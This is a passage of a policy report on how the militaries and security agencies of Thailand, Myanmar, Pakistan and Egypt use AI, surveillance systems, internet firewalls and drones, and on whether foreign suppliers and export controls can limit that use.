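Soldiers have much wider powers over the Malay Muslims of Thailand's far south than over protesters in Bangkok. Martial law has applied in the provinces of Pattani, Yala and Narathiwat since 2004. An emergency decree was added in 2005, though governments have since lifted it in some districts. Where both apply, the security forces can hold a suspect for up to 37 days without charge. The authorities distrust the local population, but they also face an insurgency that had killed some 7,000 people by 2021.

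In 2019 the authorities told mobile customers in the region to register their SIM cards again, this time with a face scan. Officials said this would stop insurgents from setting off bombs with anonymous phones. As at Myanmar's border, this is a limited use of AI, because the software only checks that people match their own records. The registrations also give investigators a reliable name for nearly every local number, which would make a location-tracking product like Circles more useful.

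Citizen Lab's 2022 report also mentions plans for more than 8,000 AI-enabled cameras in the region. The plans do not show how many cameras can match faces today or whether any have led to arrests.

The report adds that the authorities had reportedly begun taking DNA samples from residents against their will. Investigators do not need AI to compare these samples with traces left on a weapon or bomb fragment. Because a partial match can indicate that a trace came from a relative, one man's sample can also expose his brothers to suspicion.

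ISOC has been building a data centre that could bring such records together. At the 2025 hearing, Pawakapan cited official documents showing that it collects travel, vehicle and civil registration records. ISOC's spokesman replied that the centre did not store such personal information but did hold special security data on the three southern provinces.

### Has the army started using AI?

Nothing in the evidence on Big Sister or the fake Facebook accounts points to AI. The Facebook network used stock photographs, and Big Sister's main advantage was access to private information. Winthai told the committee that the army's "social listening", its monitoring of online discussion, only tracked keywords, which ordinary software can do. A language model could find criticism, such as a joke about the king, that avoided the expected words, but there is no public evidence that the army uses one for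 this.

The police are more open about their AI. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Thailand* (2026) describes a police robot, AI Police Cyborg 1.0, that runs facial recognition on live video from cameras and drones. It had reportedly helped catch 14 fugitives by May 2025. Police and civilian agencies also plan a centre that will use AI to search social media for drug sales. The same tools could search for political posts, though that is not the centre's stated purpose.

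In 2026 the army still seemed to rely mainly on people for its online messages. Prachatai's *Digital Battlefield* (2026) covers the army's online campaign during the border conflict with Cambodia, including the role of influencers. Prachatai also reported that the government gave 9.8 million baht, about $300,000, to an information centre led by a senior air force officer to counter Cambodian messaging.

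Fake AI images have entered Thai politics. In June 2026 ISOC warned people not to share AI-altered pictures of the king and queen, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *ISOC work* (2026). That November, a picture spread online that appeared to show young protesters clashing with the authorities outside Bangkok's Grand Palace. Thai PBS Verify's *Viral Thailand Grand Palace clash photo exposed as AI-generated fake* (2026) showed that the real rally had been peaceful and had taken place at the Democracy Monument. The image could have discredited the protesters, but there is no public evidence that the army made it.

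There is no well-documented case of the Thai army using AI-generated content against its critics, but this is only weak evidence that it has not. Cheap image generators can now produce a new face for every fake account, and these faces would be harder to trace than the stock photographs used in the Facebook network.

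## How much AI is there in these militaries' drones and weapons?

Thailand's army advertises the AI in its attack drones, though it has shown no sign of using AI in its online campaigns. It says the drones can finish an attack after an enemy jams their radio signal. None of the other three militaries has made such a specific claim. Pakistan's air force and Egypt's presidency also say they use AI but give few details. Myanmar's army has fought by far the largest drone war of the four, mostly with cheap aircraft that people steer by hand. There is no good evidence that any of these militaries has a weapon that chooses its own targets.

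### A ladder of autonomy

Sellers call almost any drone with an autopilot "autonomous", so a more useful measure is which parts of an attack a person still carries out. The least autonomous drones are remotely controlled by a pilot, who watches live video from the drone and steers it by radio. Most first-person-view (FPV) drones work this way, and the pilot crashes them into the target. If jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot can no longer steer.

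The next level is automatic navigation. An operator enters coordinates, and the drone works out its position from satellite signals and motion sensors, then corrects its course until it arrives. This takes ordinary arithmetic rather than AI. The drone can hit a barracks or an airfield, but not a truck that has driven away since launch.

The next level up is final steering, in which a person picks a target on the screen and software flies the last part of the route. The software finds the same object in each frame of video, measures how far it has drifted from the centre of the picture and turns the drone towards it. Many such programs use a model trained on images, which makes them AI, though simpler ones only match patterns of light and dark. The calculation happens on board, so jamming the radio does not stop it.

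At the highest level of autonomy, target selection, software searches an area, classifies what the camera shows and attacks anything that fits its instructions. Without a person checking its decisions, it would have to tell a tank from a tractor, or a fighter from a farmer.

| System | Likely rung | Evidence of AI | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai army's new attack drones | Final steering, or possibly just a held course | The army's own claim | Mainly outward |
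| Myanmar's converted farm drones and FPV drones | Remote control | None | Inward |
| Myanmar's delta-wing attack drones | Automatic navigation | None | Inward |
| Pakistan's guided rockets and cruise missiles | Automatic navigation | None | Outward |
| Pakistani air force drones in exercises | Unclear | The air force's own claim, without details | Mainly outward |
| Egypt's reported autonomous drones | Unknown | A press summary that names no weapon | Unknown |

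### Thailand's answer to jamming

The Thai drones belong to the army's Phoenix Unit, whose commander, Colonel Nattakorn Reuntib, presented them to reporters. According to The Nation Thailand, AI in the flight controls lets a drone stay accurate and complete its final approach even if it loses its control signal.

This could describe a drone that tracks its target or one that simply holds its course. The difference matters if the target moves. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in three seconds, so a drone that lost its signal three seconds before impact and held its course could easily miss, while one that tracked the vehicle on camera would turn with it. Nattakorn named armoured vehicles among the intended targets, so tracking would be more useful, but he did not explain how the software works or describe a test.

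The parts for each drone set cost about 500,000 baht (roughly $15,000). The army considers that cheap compared with the vehicles and fortifications it wants to destroy.

The demand for such weapons grew out of the border fighting with Cambodia in 2025. Thai officers reported that Cambodian drones had attacked their troops in swarms and flown near airports, weapons depots and offshore oil platforms. The Nation Thailand's *Full-scale drone war* (2026) reports that the armed forces then reviewed their arms purchases for the 2027 budget year, giving priority to drones, defences against them and production in Thailand. The army is setting up a drone warfare centre and a drone battalion. It sorts its drones into five classes by size, from large ones for strikes deep in enemy territory to tiny ones for stopping other drones. These classes don't indicate how autonomous the drones are, and the published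 plan sets no goal for AI.

The navy flies unmanned helicopters and small fixed-wing drones for surveillance and finding targets. The air force has a drone plan that runs to 2047.

These weapons are mostly directed at Cambodia, but some of the aircraft are also used within Thailand. The Phoenix Unit trains marines and police as well as soldiers, and its drones support operations against telephone scam networks in the army's northern region. The police want drones for royal security, intelligence gathering and crime prevention. They could also use them to watch protests, especially since their AI robot already runs facial recognition on drone video. None of this shows that the army has used armed drones against Thai citizens.

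### Farm drones against the generals

After the 2021 coup, Myanmar's new resistance groups had few guns and no aircraft, but they could buy Chinese crop-spraying drones powerful enough to carry mortar rounds. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which draws on interviews with fighters, army defectors and journalists, dates their first reported drone attack to December 2021. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups.

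The drones mattered most in Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies began in northern Shan State in October 2023. Myanmar's army had spent decades fortifying hilltops and towns there, and its opponents had never had the artillery or jets to break those defences. A soldier who retreated from one battle described bombs from drones falling "one batch after another like rain". *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) estimates that the attackers probably dropped more than 20,000 of them during the operation.

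Accounts of these battles often mention swarms. Engineers normally use that word for drones that coordinate through software, but in Myanmar it seems to have meant many pilots flying many drones at once.

By the end of 2024, resistance groups had taken over 40 percent of the country. Arnold also cites a BBC estimate that the military had stable control of only 21 percent, with the rest contested.

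### How the military caught up

Myanmar's generals had owned drones since 2014 but used them mainly for reconnaissance. They had jets and saw little use for crop-spraying drones. One frontline officer later told AFP, in a story carried by SpaceWar, "We were very weak in technology and suffered much."

In mid-2024 Myanmar's military bought between 2,000 and 3,000 Chinese farm drones and refitted them for combat. That July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train field units. Russia sold it two types of surveillance drone the same year, according to Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher. By the end of 2025 it appeared to have 19 drone models.

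Myanmar's military has a small triangular drone that crashes into its target. Davis reports in *Myanmar's drone warfare directorate rolls out new UCAV* that it first appeared in video from Rakhine State in December 2024 and had reached Karen State, on the other side of the country, by January. The military built at least one of these drones from styrofoam and plastic board. The drone resembles Iran's much larger Shahed-136, which flies to coordinates entered before launch. If it works the same way, it needs an autopilot but no AI.

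ACLED writes that the military's suicide drones hover, "identify targets, and then launch their own attacks". This more probably describes pilots searching through a camera than software selecting targets. ACLED's list of the military's drones mentions night vision and video but no target-selection software, and Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) describes the FPV drones as remotely piloted.

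According to Karen News, the army turned to FPV drones on that front in November 2026 because stray artillery shells had landed in Thailand, which protested, and because newly conscripted troops had suffered heavy losses in a failed advance. This account comes from the army's opponents, who also say they shot down several of the drones. Such drones can also cause border incidents. In 2025 the Thai military said that a drone apparently belonging to Myanmar's army had "lost control and crashed on the Thai side", EurAsian Times reported.

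Jammers changed the balance as much as new drones did. They drown out the radio signal between pilot and drone, and the drone may then crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. By 2025 almost all the military's major bases had improved jammers. These covered four frequency channels at a range of up to a kilometre, while most resistance drones used only three channels. One small group in Sagaing Region lost seven drones and went back to fighting on foot.

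Jamming can also endanger people on the ground. In November 2023 it brought down a resistance drone carrying a bomb, which destroyed a monastery in the town of Muse and injured a novice monk.

A pilot can avoid jamming without AI by controlling the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Sources disagree about whether Myanmar's resistance has adopted these drones. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, writes that it has, while Arnold finds no shift to them even during 2025. Some units may have tried a few without the practice spreading.

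Cost was another obstacle for the resistance. A farm drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 two years later, partly because China had restricted exports. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* had recorded 40 drone strikes by the military and 12 by anti-coup militias as of 25 February 2026.

### What the air war has done to civilians

By May 2025 ACLED had counted more than 570 military drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, including 158 civilians. But ACLED records a strike during active fighting as part of the battle, so the count leaves out many attacks on armed opponents. The true death toll is therefore higher, and the civilian share is probably lower than these figures suggest.

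Ordinary aircraft remain a greater danger than drones. Myanmar's military carried out 197 airstrikes in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in the same months of 2025. An ACLED analyst said in The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025) that reconnaissance drones increasingly guide these strikes. Drones may therefore have contributed to many deaths attributed to jets in the statistics.

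Some of the military's newest aircraft are less advanced than its drones. A paramotor is a paraglider with an engine, from which soldiers drop bombs by hand. A gyrocopter is a light aircraft with a free-spinning rotor. The Guardian (2026) reports ACLED's counts of attacks with both:

| Aircraft | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramotors | 2 | 353 | More than 100 (January–May) |
| Gyrocopters | – | 69 | 74 (January–April) |

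Both need a crew on board, so their spread is evidence that this military is not steadily replacing people with machines. It uses whatever is cheap and can reach villages that cannot shoot back.

The number of recorded strikes can fall even when the number of deaths does not. After General Ye Win Oo took command in March 2026, groups of two to five jets began to bomb single targets repeatedly. ACLED counts several strikes on one place in a day as one event, so its count fell while each event became deadlier. Six attacks on prisons run by resistance groups killed 153 people. In late November, Radio Free Asia reported 46 air attacks in nine days that killed 89 civilians.

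ACLED put the war's death toll on all sides at 100,114 in July 2026, according to Japan Today.

### Did drones turn the war?

Myanmar's military had recaptured about 27 towns by July 2026, along with main roads to the Chinese and Thai borders, according to ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026). It is hard to tell how much drones contributed to these gains because conscription, airstrikes and Chinese diplomacy all increased at about the same time.

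The strongest example of drones helping Myanmar's army is Bhamo, a town in Kachin State. Rebels attacked it in December 2024 and quickly captured its airport, but army drones with thermal cameras then made it much harder for them to advance, even at night. Drones also helped the army retake villages in northern Shan State.

Lashio is the best counterexample. It was the military's largest loss in Operation 1027, and the military got it back in April 2025 without a battle. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* describes how the ethnic army that held the city withdrew after China brokered a ceasefire, and escorted government troops in. That October, another group agreed to give up two more towns, including the ruby-mining centre of Mogoke.

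Conscription gave the military the soldiers to exploit these openings. Arnold writes that the military's 2025 offensives used more than 70,000 new conscripts. *An army of unwilling soldiers* (Khin Yi Yi Zaw, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the military was training its 30th intake, while resistance groups were attracting fewer volunteers. Deserters put each intake at about 5,000 men, which would make a total of around 150,000 if every intake was that large, though many will have died, deserted or surrendered.

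In July 2026, one Myanmar junta battalion had 152 people at the front, of whom 109 were conscripts and 22 were regular soldiers, according to Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops*. The figures come from a leaked roster provided by an officer who had defected, and one battalion may not be typical.

DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026) uses ACLED's records to compare ground fighting with air attacks. Clashes levelled off after 2024, but military airstrikes kept rising and reached their highest level in 2025. This is consistent with an army that relies on air power to spare its weak infantry, but it does not show that air power caused the gains.

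The drones seem to have helped most in sieges and fights for towns, where targets were close together. Arnold doubts that they can pacify large rural areas, and ACLED expects no decisive victory soon, since resistance groups have been returning to guerrilla warfare. These groups can still do serious damage with their own drones. In May 2025, Kachin fighters used one to bring down a military transport helicopter, according to Stratsea.

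### Pakistan's rockets and "AI-enabled" exercises

Pakistan and India both used large numbers of drones during their four-day conflict in May 2025. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. Each government had reasons to exaggerate. The numbers are also weak evidence of AI use, since a drone sent to make the enemy switch on its radars can follow a preset route without AI.

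Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command that August. Its guided rockets, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles need accurate coordinates, which satellites can help provide. The air force runs the Space Command in charge of Pakistan's military satellites, so the army's rockets would depend on air force data. Quwa's *Beyond the ‘Multi-Domain Operations’ Buzzword* argues that the two commands are becoming parts of one system under the Chief of Defence Forces, who is also the army chief. It also points to signs of a possible Drone Force. Quwa's founder presents this as his own reading, because the military has not explained the structure.

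AI could help such a system by searching satellite images for vehicles or new buildings, a job that otherwise takes analysts many hours. Quwa does not report that Pakistan uses AI this way. Once a rocket has its target's coordinates, it needs only automatic navigation.

Pakistan's air force makes bolder claims. In February 2026 it held an exercise called Golden Eagle with a "special focus on AI-enabled and net-centric operations", according to CW Pakistan's *PAF Conducts ‘Golden Eagle’ Exercise Focusing On AI Enabled Operations* (2026), which relies on a military statement. Crewed aircraft flew alongside drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking. The statement credits AI with better decisions and precision but does not mention any decision that software made, so the drones could have had any level of autonomy.

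Most of this equipment is for a war with India, and long-range missiles would be of little use against a crowd in Lahore, but armed drones can be used inside Pakistan. In September 2015 the army announced that its own drone, the Burraq, had killed three militants in North Waziristan, near the Afghan border.

### Egypt's autonomous drones

Evidence of AI in drones and weapons is scarcest for Egypt. State-owned arms factories have displayed locally built drones at Cairo's defence fairs since 2021, but a drone on display may be years away from service or never enter it. The air force has also flown armed Chinese drones in Sinai, where the army fought a long campaign against a branch of Islamic State. A pilot on the ground normally controls these aircraft.

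The OECD's *Egypt Develops Autonomous Military AI Systems, Raising Regional Concerns* says that Egypt is rapidly bringing AI into drones, intelligence and command systems, partly to avoid depending on foreign software, and that this worries Israel. The entry is a computer-generated summary of press coverage and does not name a drone, a developer or a test. The OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's view.

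The claim about command systems matches the Egyptian presidency's description of the Octagon, the new headquarters near Cairo. But that description is publicity from the same government, and it cannot confirm that a drone flies autonomously.

### Pilots, mechanics and infantry

Drones still need people on the ground to operate and maintain them. Thailand's Phoenix Unit has run 11 courses and trained more than 400 pilots, and its members repair and modify drones in the field. In April 2026 the country's defence minister proposed linking the unit with a state training centre for drone pilots, according to Thairath's *Defense Minister Reviews Thai-Made Military Equipment, Orders Upgrading Army Drones* (2026).

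Software that steers a drone in the last seconds of flight would reduce some of this work. The pilot would need less skill and could prepare the next drone sooner. Someone would still have to charge the batteries, attach the explosives, launch the drone and choose the target.

Attacks on well-defended places take far more preparation. In November 2024, resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army base at Meiktila, in central Myanmar, and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. The attack had taken nearly a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones in the trials and the operation.

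Myanmar's military also now allows lower-ranking officers to authorise airstrikes ahead of an advance, according to ACLED. This lets the air force act faster, but it makes the generals depend on the judgement and loyalty of more subordinates, which would matter in a coup as well as in a war.

Above all, drones cannot occupy a town. A conscript who defected in Rakhine State in 2025 told Burma News International that he had watched a commander's aide shoot two soldiers for retreating. Officers would have little reason to force men forward like this if machines could take their place.

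## Who supplies the technology, and can suppliers limit its use?

Chinese, European, Israeli, Emirati and North American companies supply most of the surveillance equipment in these four countries. A supplier's departure can make a system more expensive to run and slower to improve, but it rarely stops a determined buyer. When the Canadian company Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, a Chinese company replaced it the same year and reused some of its hardware. Sandvine later left Egypt too, under American pressure, but the authorities there still block hundreds of websites.

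### From maker to user

Foreign makers often sell through local firms, which import, install and maintain the equipment. Amnesty International traced Sandvine's shipments to three Pakistani companies: Inbox, SN Skies and A Hamson. In Myanmar, Fulcrum names Fisca Security & Communication and Naung Yoe Technologies as the importers of Chinese cameras. Human Rights Myanmar identifies another local firm, Mascots Group, as a broker for internet-inspection and location-tracking systems.

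| Country | Maker | Intermediary | System | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Sandvine (Canada) | Inbox, SN Skies, A Hamson | First national firewall | Telecoms regulator |
| Pakistan | Geedge Networks (China) | A Hamson; ELC Solutions for servers | WMS 2.0 firewall | Telecoms regulator |
| Pakistan | Niagara Networks (US) | Not known | Fibre-optic taps for both firewalls | Telecoms regulator |
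| Pakistan | Thales (France) | Geedge | Software licensing for WMS 2.0 | Telecoms regulator |
| Pakistan | Utimaco (Germany) | Datafusion (UAE), which also makes the monitoring centre | LIMS phone interception | Armed forces and ISI |
| Myanmar | Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua (China) | Fisca, Naung Yoe | Safe City cameras | Military authorities |
| Myanmar | Geedge Networks (China) | Mascots Group, reportedly | National firewall | Military authorities, through phone companies |
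| Myanmar | CEIEC (China) | Mascots Group, reportedly | Location tracking | Military authorities |
| Egypt | Honeywell (US) | None named | Cameras in the new capital | The military-controlled city company |
| Egypt | Sandvine (Canada) | Not known | Website blocking | The government, through phone companies |
| Thailand | NSO Group (Israel) | Not known | Pegasus spyware | An unidentified state agency |

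Drone makers are a separate group of suppliers. Militaries usually buy larger drones from a state-owned company or from a maker whose government must approve the sale.

| Buyer | Main foreign sellers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | AVIC (China) | Wing Loong armed drones |
| Pakistan | AVIC and CASC (China), Baykar (Turkey) | Wing Loong II, CH-4, Bayraktar TB2 |
| Myanmar | CASC and farm-drone makers (China), Russian firms | CH-3A, converted crop sprayers, Orlan-10E |
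| Thailand | Elbit Systems (Israel) | Hermes surveillance drones |

A maker may not know where its product ends up, or may choose not to find out. Niagara Networks told Amnesty that it often does not know its end customers and sells mainly to the finance, healthcare and energy industries, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. Its account is plausible because a device that copies traffic from a fibre-optic cable is useful to both bank security teams and censors.

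Corporate histories can be just as hard to follow. Datafusion was once part of Nokia Siemens Networks, then became Trovicor, and was later run by executives from the French surveillance company Nexa. The German government refused to tell its parliament whether it had licensed exports by Datafusion or Utimaco.

Amnesty contacted 20 companies about its findings on Pakistan, and only Niagara and Sandvine's successor replied. Utimaco and Datafusion had answered earlier questions but did not respond to the findings.

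### How Geedge replaced Sandvine in Pakistan

Sandvine's products sort internet traffic by type. A phone company can use them to stop video downloads from slowing down calls, and a government can use the same function to block news sites. The American investment firm Francisco Partners bought Sandvine in 2017, and Sandvine's equipment went into Pakistan's first national firewall the following year.

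Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall* (2025). Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes the exit to pressure from US sanctions. But the United States did not restrict trade with Sandvine until February 2024, so at most the company was trying to avoid future sanctions.

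Geedge quickly stepped in to supply Pakistan. Its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, helped to create the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, and set up Geedge to sell the technology commercially. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's leaked code. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, the paper found that China uses Geedge's main product, which Pakistan had bought, as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems.

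Much of the old installation stayed in place. Geedge's early version ran partly on Sandvine hardware and kept the Niagara devices that tapped the cables. A Hamson, one of Sandvine's local partners, helped install and maintain the replacement. ELINC China, a Chinese state-owned company, shipped new servers to ELC Solutions, another Pakistani firm.

Sandvine's successor, AppLogic Networks, told The Globe and Mail that it had not known about Geedge, and that any reused hardware was standard equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. If so, Geedge could easily reuse the hardware, and Sandvine could have done little about it after the sale. Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025) concludes more generally that a buyer can turn exported equipment into part of a new censorship system.

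The French company Thales may have had more control. Amnesty says that Geedge's machines and software will not run without a Thales licensing component, which checks whether a customer has paid. Thales says that the software does not depend on its product and that it has nothing to do with the surveillance function, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). If Amnesty is right, Thales could have disrupted a Chinese firewall in Pakistan by refusing to renew a licence. Nobody has tested this publicly, and Geedge could probably write its own licensing software eventually.

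The change did cost Pakistan money. Media reports cited by Amnesty say the government redirected 5 billion rupees (about $18 million) in November 2023 to the digital infrastructure programme behind the firewall. Dawn reported that a cabinet committee approved another 10 billion rupees for the programme in February 2024, though it is unclear how much of this went to the firewall.

The system Pakistan bought to replace Sandvine's was better at blocking VPNs. Sandvine's exit may have hastened the upgrade, but the government might have wanted a stronger firewall anyway, especially after the protests of May 2023.

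### The American blacklist and Egypt

On 27 February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List because the company had supplied Egypt's government with deep packet inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) said Egypt used the technology to block news and target political actors and human rights activists. Qurium, a digital security group, had earlier found Sandvine equipment on the networks of Telecom Egypt and Orange Egypt, according to Security Affairs' *How operators use Sandvine to block independent media in Egypt*.

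The Entity List requires a licence to send a listed company goods covered by US export rules, but it does not forbid the company to sell its own products. Officials normally refused licences for Sandvine. The rule applied to its addresses in six countries, including Canada, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

The listing hurt Sandvine because the company relied on American parts. It lost access to important components and found it harder to win customers, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. New investors took over that summer. In September the company admitted that governments had misused its products and that its past response had been inadequate. It said it had already left 32 countries and would leave another 24, ending service to Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025 and to its other Egyptian customers by the end of 2025.

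The Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the Entity List in October 2024, before the company had finished leaving Egypt. A State Department official said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List* (2024) that the case showed "these tools work". Access Now, a digital rights group, agreed in *Proceed with caution* that sanctions had influenced the company, but wanted continued scrutiny so that other companies would not get off the list too early.

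AppLogic Networks says that Sandvine finished leaving more than 20 undemocratic countries on 31 December 2025. Eleven rights groups and news organisations then asked for proof. In their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), they counted at least 630 blocked websites in Egypt and asked what had happened to the remaining equipment.

AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business or "owns any hardware" in Egypt. But equipment that Sandvine sold would belong to the customer, so it could still be there. The company also said that its blocking and redirection features need a licence, but it did not say whether the licences on machines left in Egypt had expired or whether expiry would stop the machines from blocking sites.

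The letter's main example of continued blocking is weak evidence that Sandvine's equipment was still in use after the exit, because Egypt blocked the news site Zawia3 in February 2025, more than a month before Sandvine's deadline for leaving its government customers. A better example is the messaging service Discord, which several Egyptian internet providers blocked in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *VPN sign-ups surge in Egypt following Discord ban* (2026). The Discord block shows that Egypt could still censor the internet after Sandvine's stated departure, but the providers may have used old Sandvine machines, a competitor's product or a much simpler method, such as refusing to look up the site's address.

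### What an exit takes away

A deep packet inspection system loses some abilities faster than others when its maker stops supporting it. Blocking a named website needs only a list, which the operator can update without help. Recognising VPN traffic is harder because VPN developers keep changing how it looks, so the censor needs new detection rules. A government with an unsupported system may therefore keep blocking newspaper websites for years while becoming less able to detect VPNs.

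Spyware also becomes less effective over time because Apple and Google fix the flaws it exploits. But existing customers can keep using it for a while after new restrictions on the seller. The United States put the companies behind Predator on the Entity List in July 2023, but attempts to infect the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy's phone continued until September. His iPhone's Lockdown Mode probably protected him better than the trade restriction did.

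A supplier that leaves can also hand its network to a more compliant owner. The Norwegian company Telenor sold its Myanmar phone business in 2022, saying that the military had pressed it to activate interception equipment in breach of European sanctions. The business is now called ATOM. Human Rights Myanmar reports that ATOM and the other three mobile operators have installed Geedge's hardware in their data centres. Telenor avoided taking part in the surveillance, but its customers remained exposed to it.

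These cases suggest that a supplier's exit limits a buyer most when the product needs constant updates and no competitor can provide them. Neither condition held for long in Pakistan. It is too early to judge the effect in Egypt because nobody has publicly established what replaced Sandvine.

### Who buys facial recognition from China?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compiled 1,636 export deals for AI products between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the deals involving facial recognition and American companies made 128. Across all AI products, China's lead was smaller, at 250 deals to 215.

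The study also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition from China. They did not show the same preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so a general habit of buying Chinese goods cannot easily explain the result. They were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, and these purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their political institutions.

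That is consistent with governments buying surveillance technology when they feel threatened, but the data cannot prove that unrest caused the purchases or that the purchases weakened institutions. For example, a president planning to stay in power illegally might buy cameras, provoke protests and weaken the courts in the same year. China may also offer cheaper loans to governments that Western lenders avoid.

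Myanmar's generals took over a camera project that the elected government had started. The cameras in Naypyidaw went live seven weeks before the 2021 coup, so the timing could wrongly suggest that the military bought them to prepare for the mass protests that followed.

Counting deals also gives a pilot project with a few dozen cameras the same weight as a nationwide network. National data do not show whether the army, the police or a city council controls a system, a distinction that matters most in praetorian states.

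### Updates, spare parts and hidden access

Sellers keep some influence as long as a buyer needs them. Geedge can add features to a foreign customer's firewall through software updates after testing them in China, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. It could presumably also withhold the updates. Its staff are more closely involved than those of older suppliers were. Internet providers used to buy a program and load a list of banned sites, according to The Globe and Mail, but governments now pay a company to send a team and install the whole system.

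This closeness gives the supplier information as well as influence. The leak of more than 100,000 Geedge files exposed the locations of Pakistan's firewall equipment because the company had kept detailed records of its customer's network. An intelligence service that secretly obtained such records would learn where to tap or disable the system.

Deliberate hidden access is harder to prove. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it. There is no comparable public evidence from the four countries, but their officers have to consider the risk of hidden access whenever they buy a system they cannot inspect.

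A supplier that runs the software on its own computers has the most control over how it is used. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. But the newspaper said the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first report. None of the main systems in Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar or Thailand is known to depend on a foreign cloud.

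Drone sellers have a different kind of influence over buyers because drones crash, wear out and need trained crews. Large armed drones also need compatible engines, cameras and missiles. Small drones need less support, and restrictions on selling them may hurt the weaker side more. China's export limits helped to double the price that Myanmar's resistance paid for farm drones, while the military still bought thousands of them in 2024.

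### How buyers avoid depending on one seller

Buying from several companies is the simplest protection against a supplier limiting how its technology is used. Myanmar's authorities have cameras from three Chinese makers and sometimes run cheaper recognition software from elsewhere, so no single company could shut down the whole network. However, parts from different makers may not work together well.

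Thailand and Egypt are trying to build more drones at home, and Pakistan has its own armed drone, the Burraq. Local assembly offers less protection from suppliers' restrictions if the motors, chips and cameras still come from abroad. But restrictions can also push a manufacturer to replace foreign parts. In 2020 Canada stopped exporting the cameras that Turkey's Baykar used on its TB2 drone, after Azerbaijan flew the drone in its war with Armenia. Baykar switched to a Turkish camera and kept exporting the drone.

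Open-weight AI models remove most of the supplier's influence over software. A military can run a model on its own computers and train it further on its own documents. The developer cannot see how the military uses the model or switch it off. A licence may forbid military use, but enforcing it against a foreign intelligence agency would be nearly impossible.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta said that its terms did not allow this use, but the researchers were able to adapt the model without its permission.

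The version they reportedly used has 13 billion internal numbers, which take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. Engineers can round them to half a byte each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but shrinks it to 6.5 gigabytes, small enough to run on a single graphics card made for video games. Processing millions of recorded calls would take far more computing power, so controls on advanced chips could still limit the scale of such work.

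None of the surveillance or command systems documented in the four countries is known to use a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. An army that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no supplier's contract or shipping record, so this lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for cameras or firewalls.

The Geedge leak could have a similar effect on firewalls. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* warns that other governments may try to copy the exposed software. This would be harder than downloading a language model, because they would still need engineers to adapt the software and hardware to run it. The leaked code also helps VPN developers find weaknesses in the firewall.

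### Are export controls worth having?

The best argument for export controls is how quickly Sandvine changed. Years of criticism from researchers had not persuaded it to leave Egypt, but within seven months of losing access to American components, it promised to leave. It also left dozens of other countries. Even if every government replaced Sandvine's technology, each had to spend time and money doing so, and some may have had to settle for a worse product.

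But Sandvine was unusually easy to pressure because it was a Western company with American suppliers and customers who cared about its reputation. Washington put Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua on the Entity List in 2019, but their cameras kept spreading through Myanmar's cities after the coup. Washington also blacklisted CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned company, for helping Venezuela's government censor the internet. Human Rights Myanmar now names CEIEC as a supplier of Myanmar's location-tracking system. CEIEC and ELINC China, which shipped the servers for Pakistan's new firewall, belong to the same state group, China Electronics Corporation.

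Critics of controls argue that driving out Western companies leaves buyers with Chinese ones that scrutinize their customers less. Pakistan is evidence for this, but keeping Western companies in the market helps only if they restrain their customers. Sandvine admitted that its response to misuse had been insufficient, which suggests that it restrained its customers very little.

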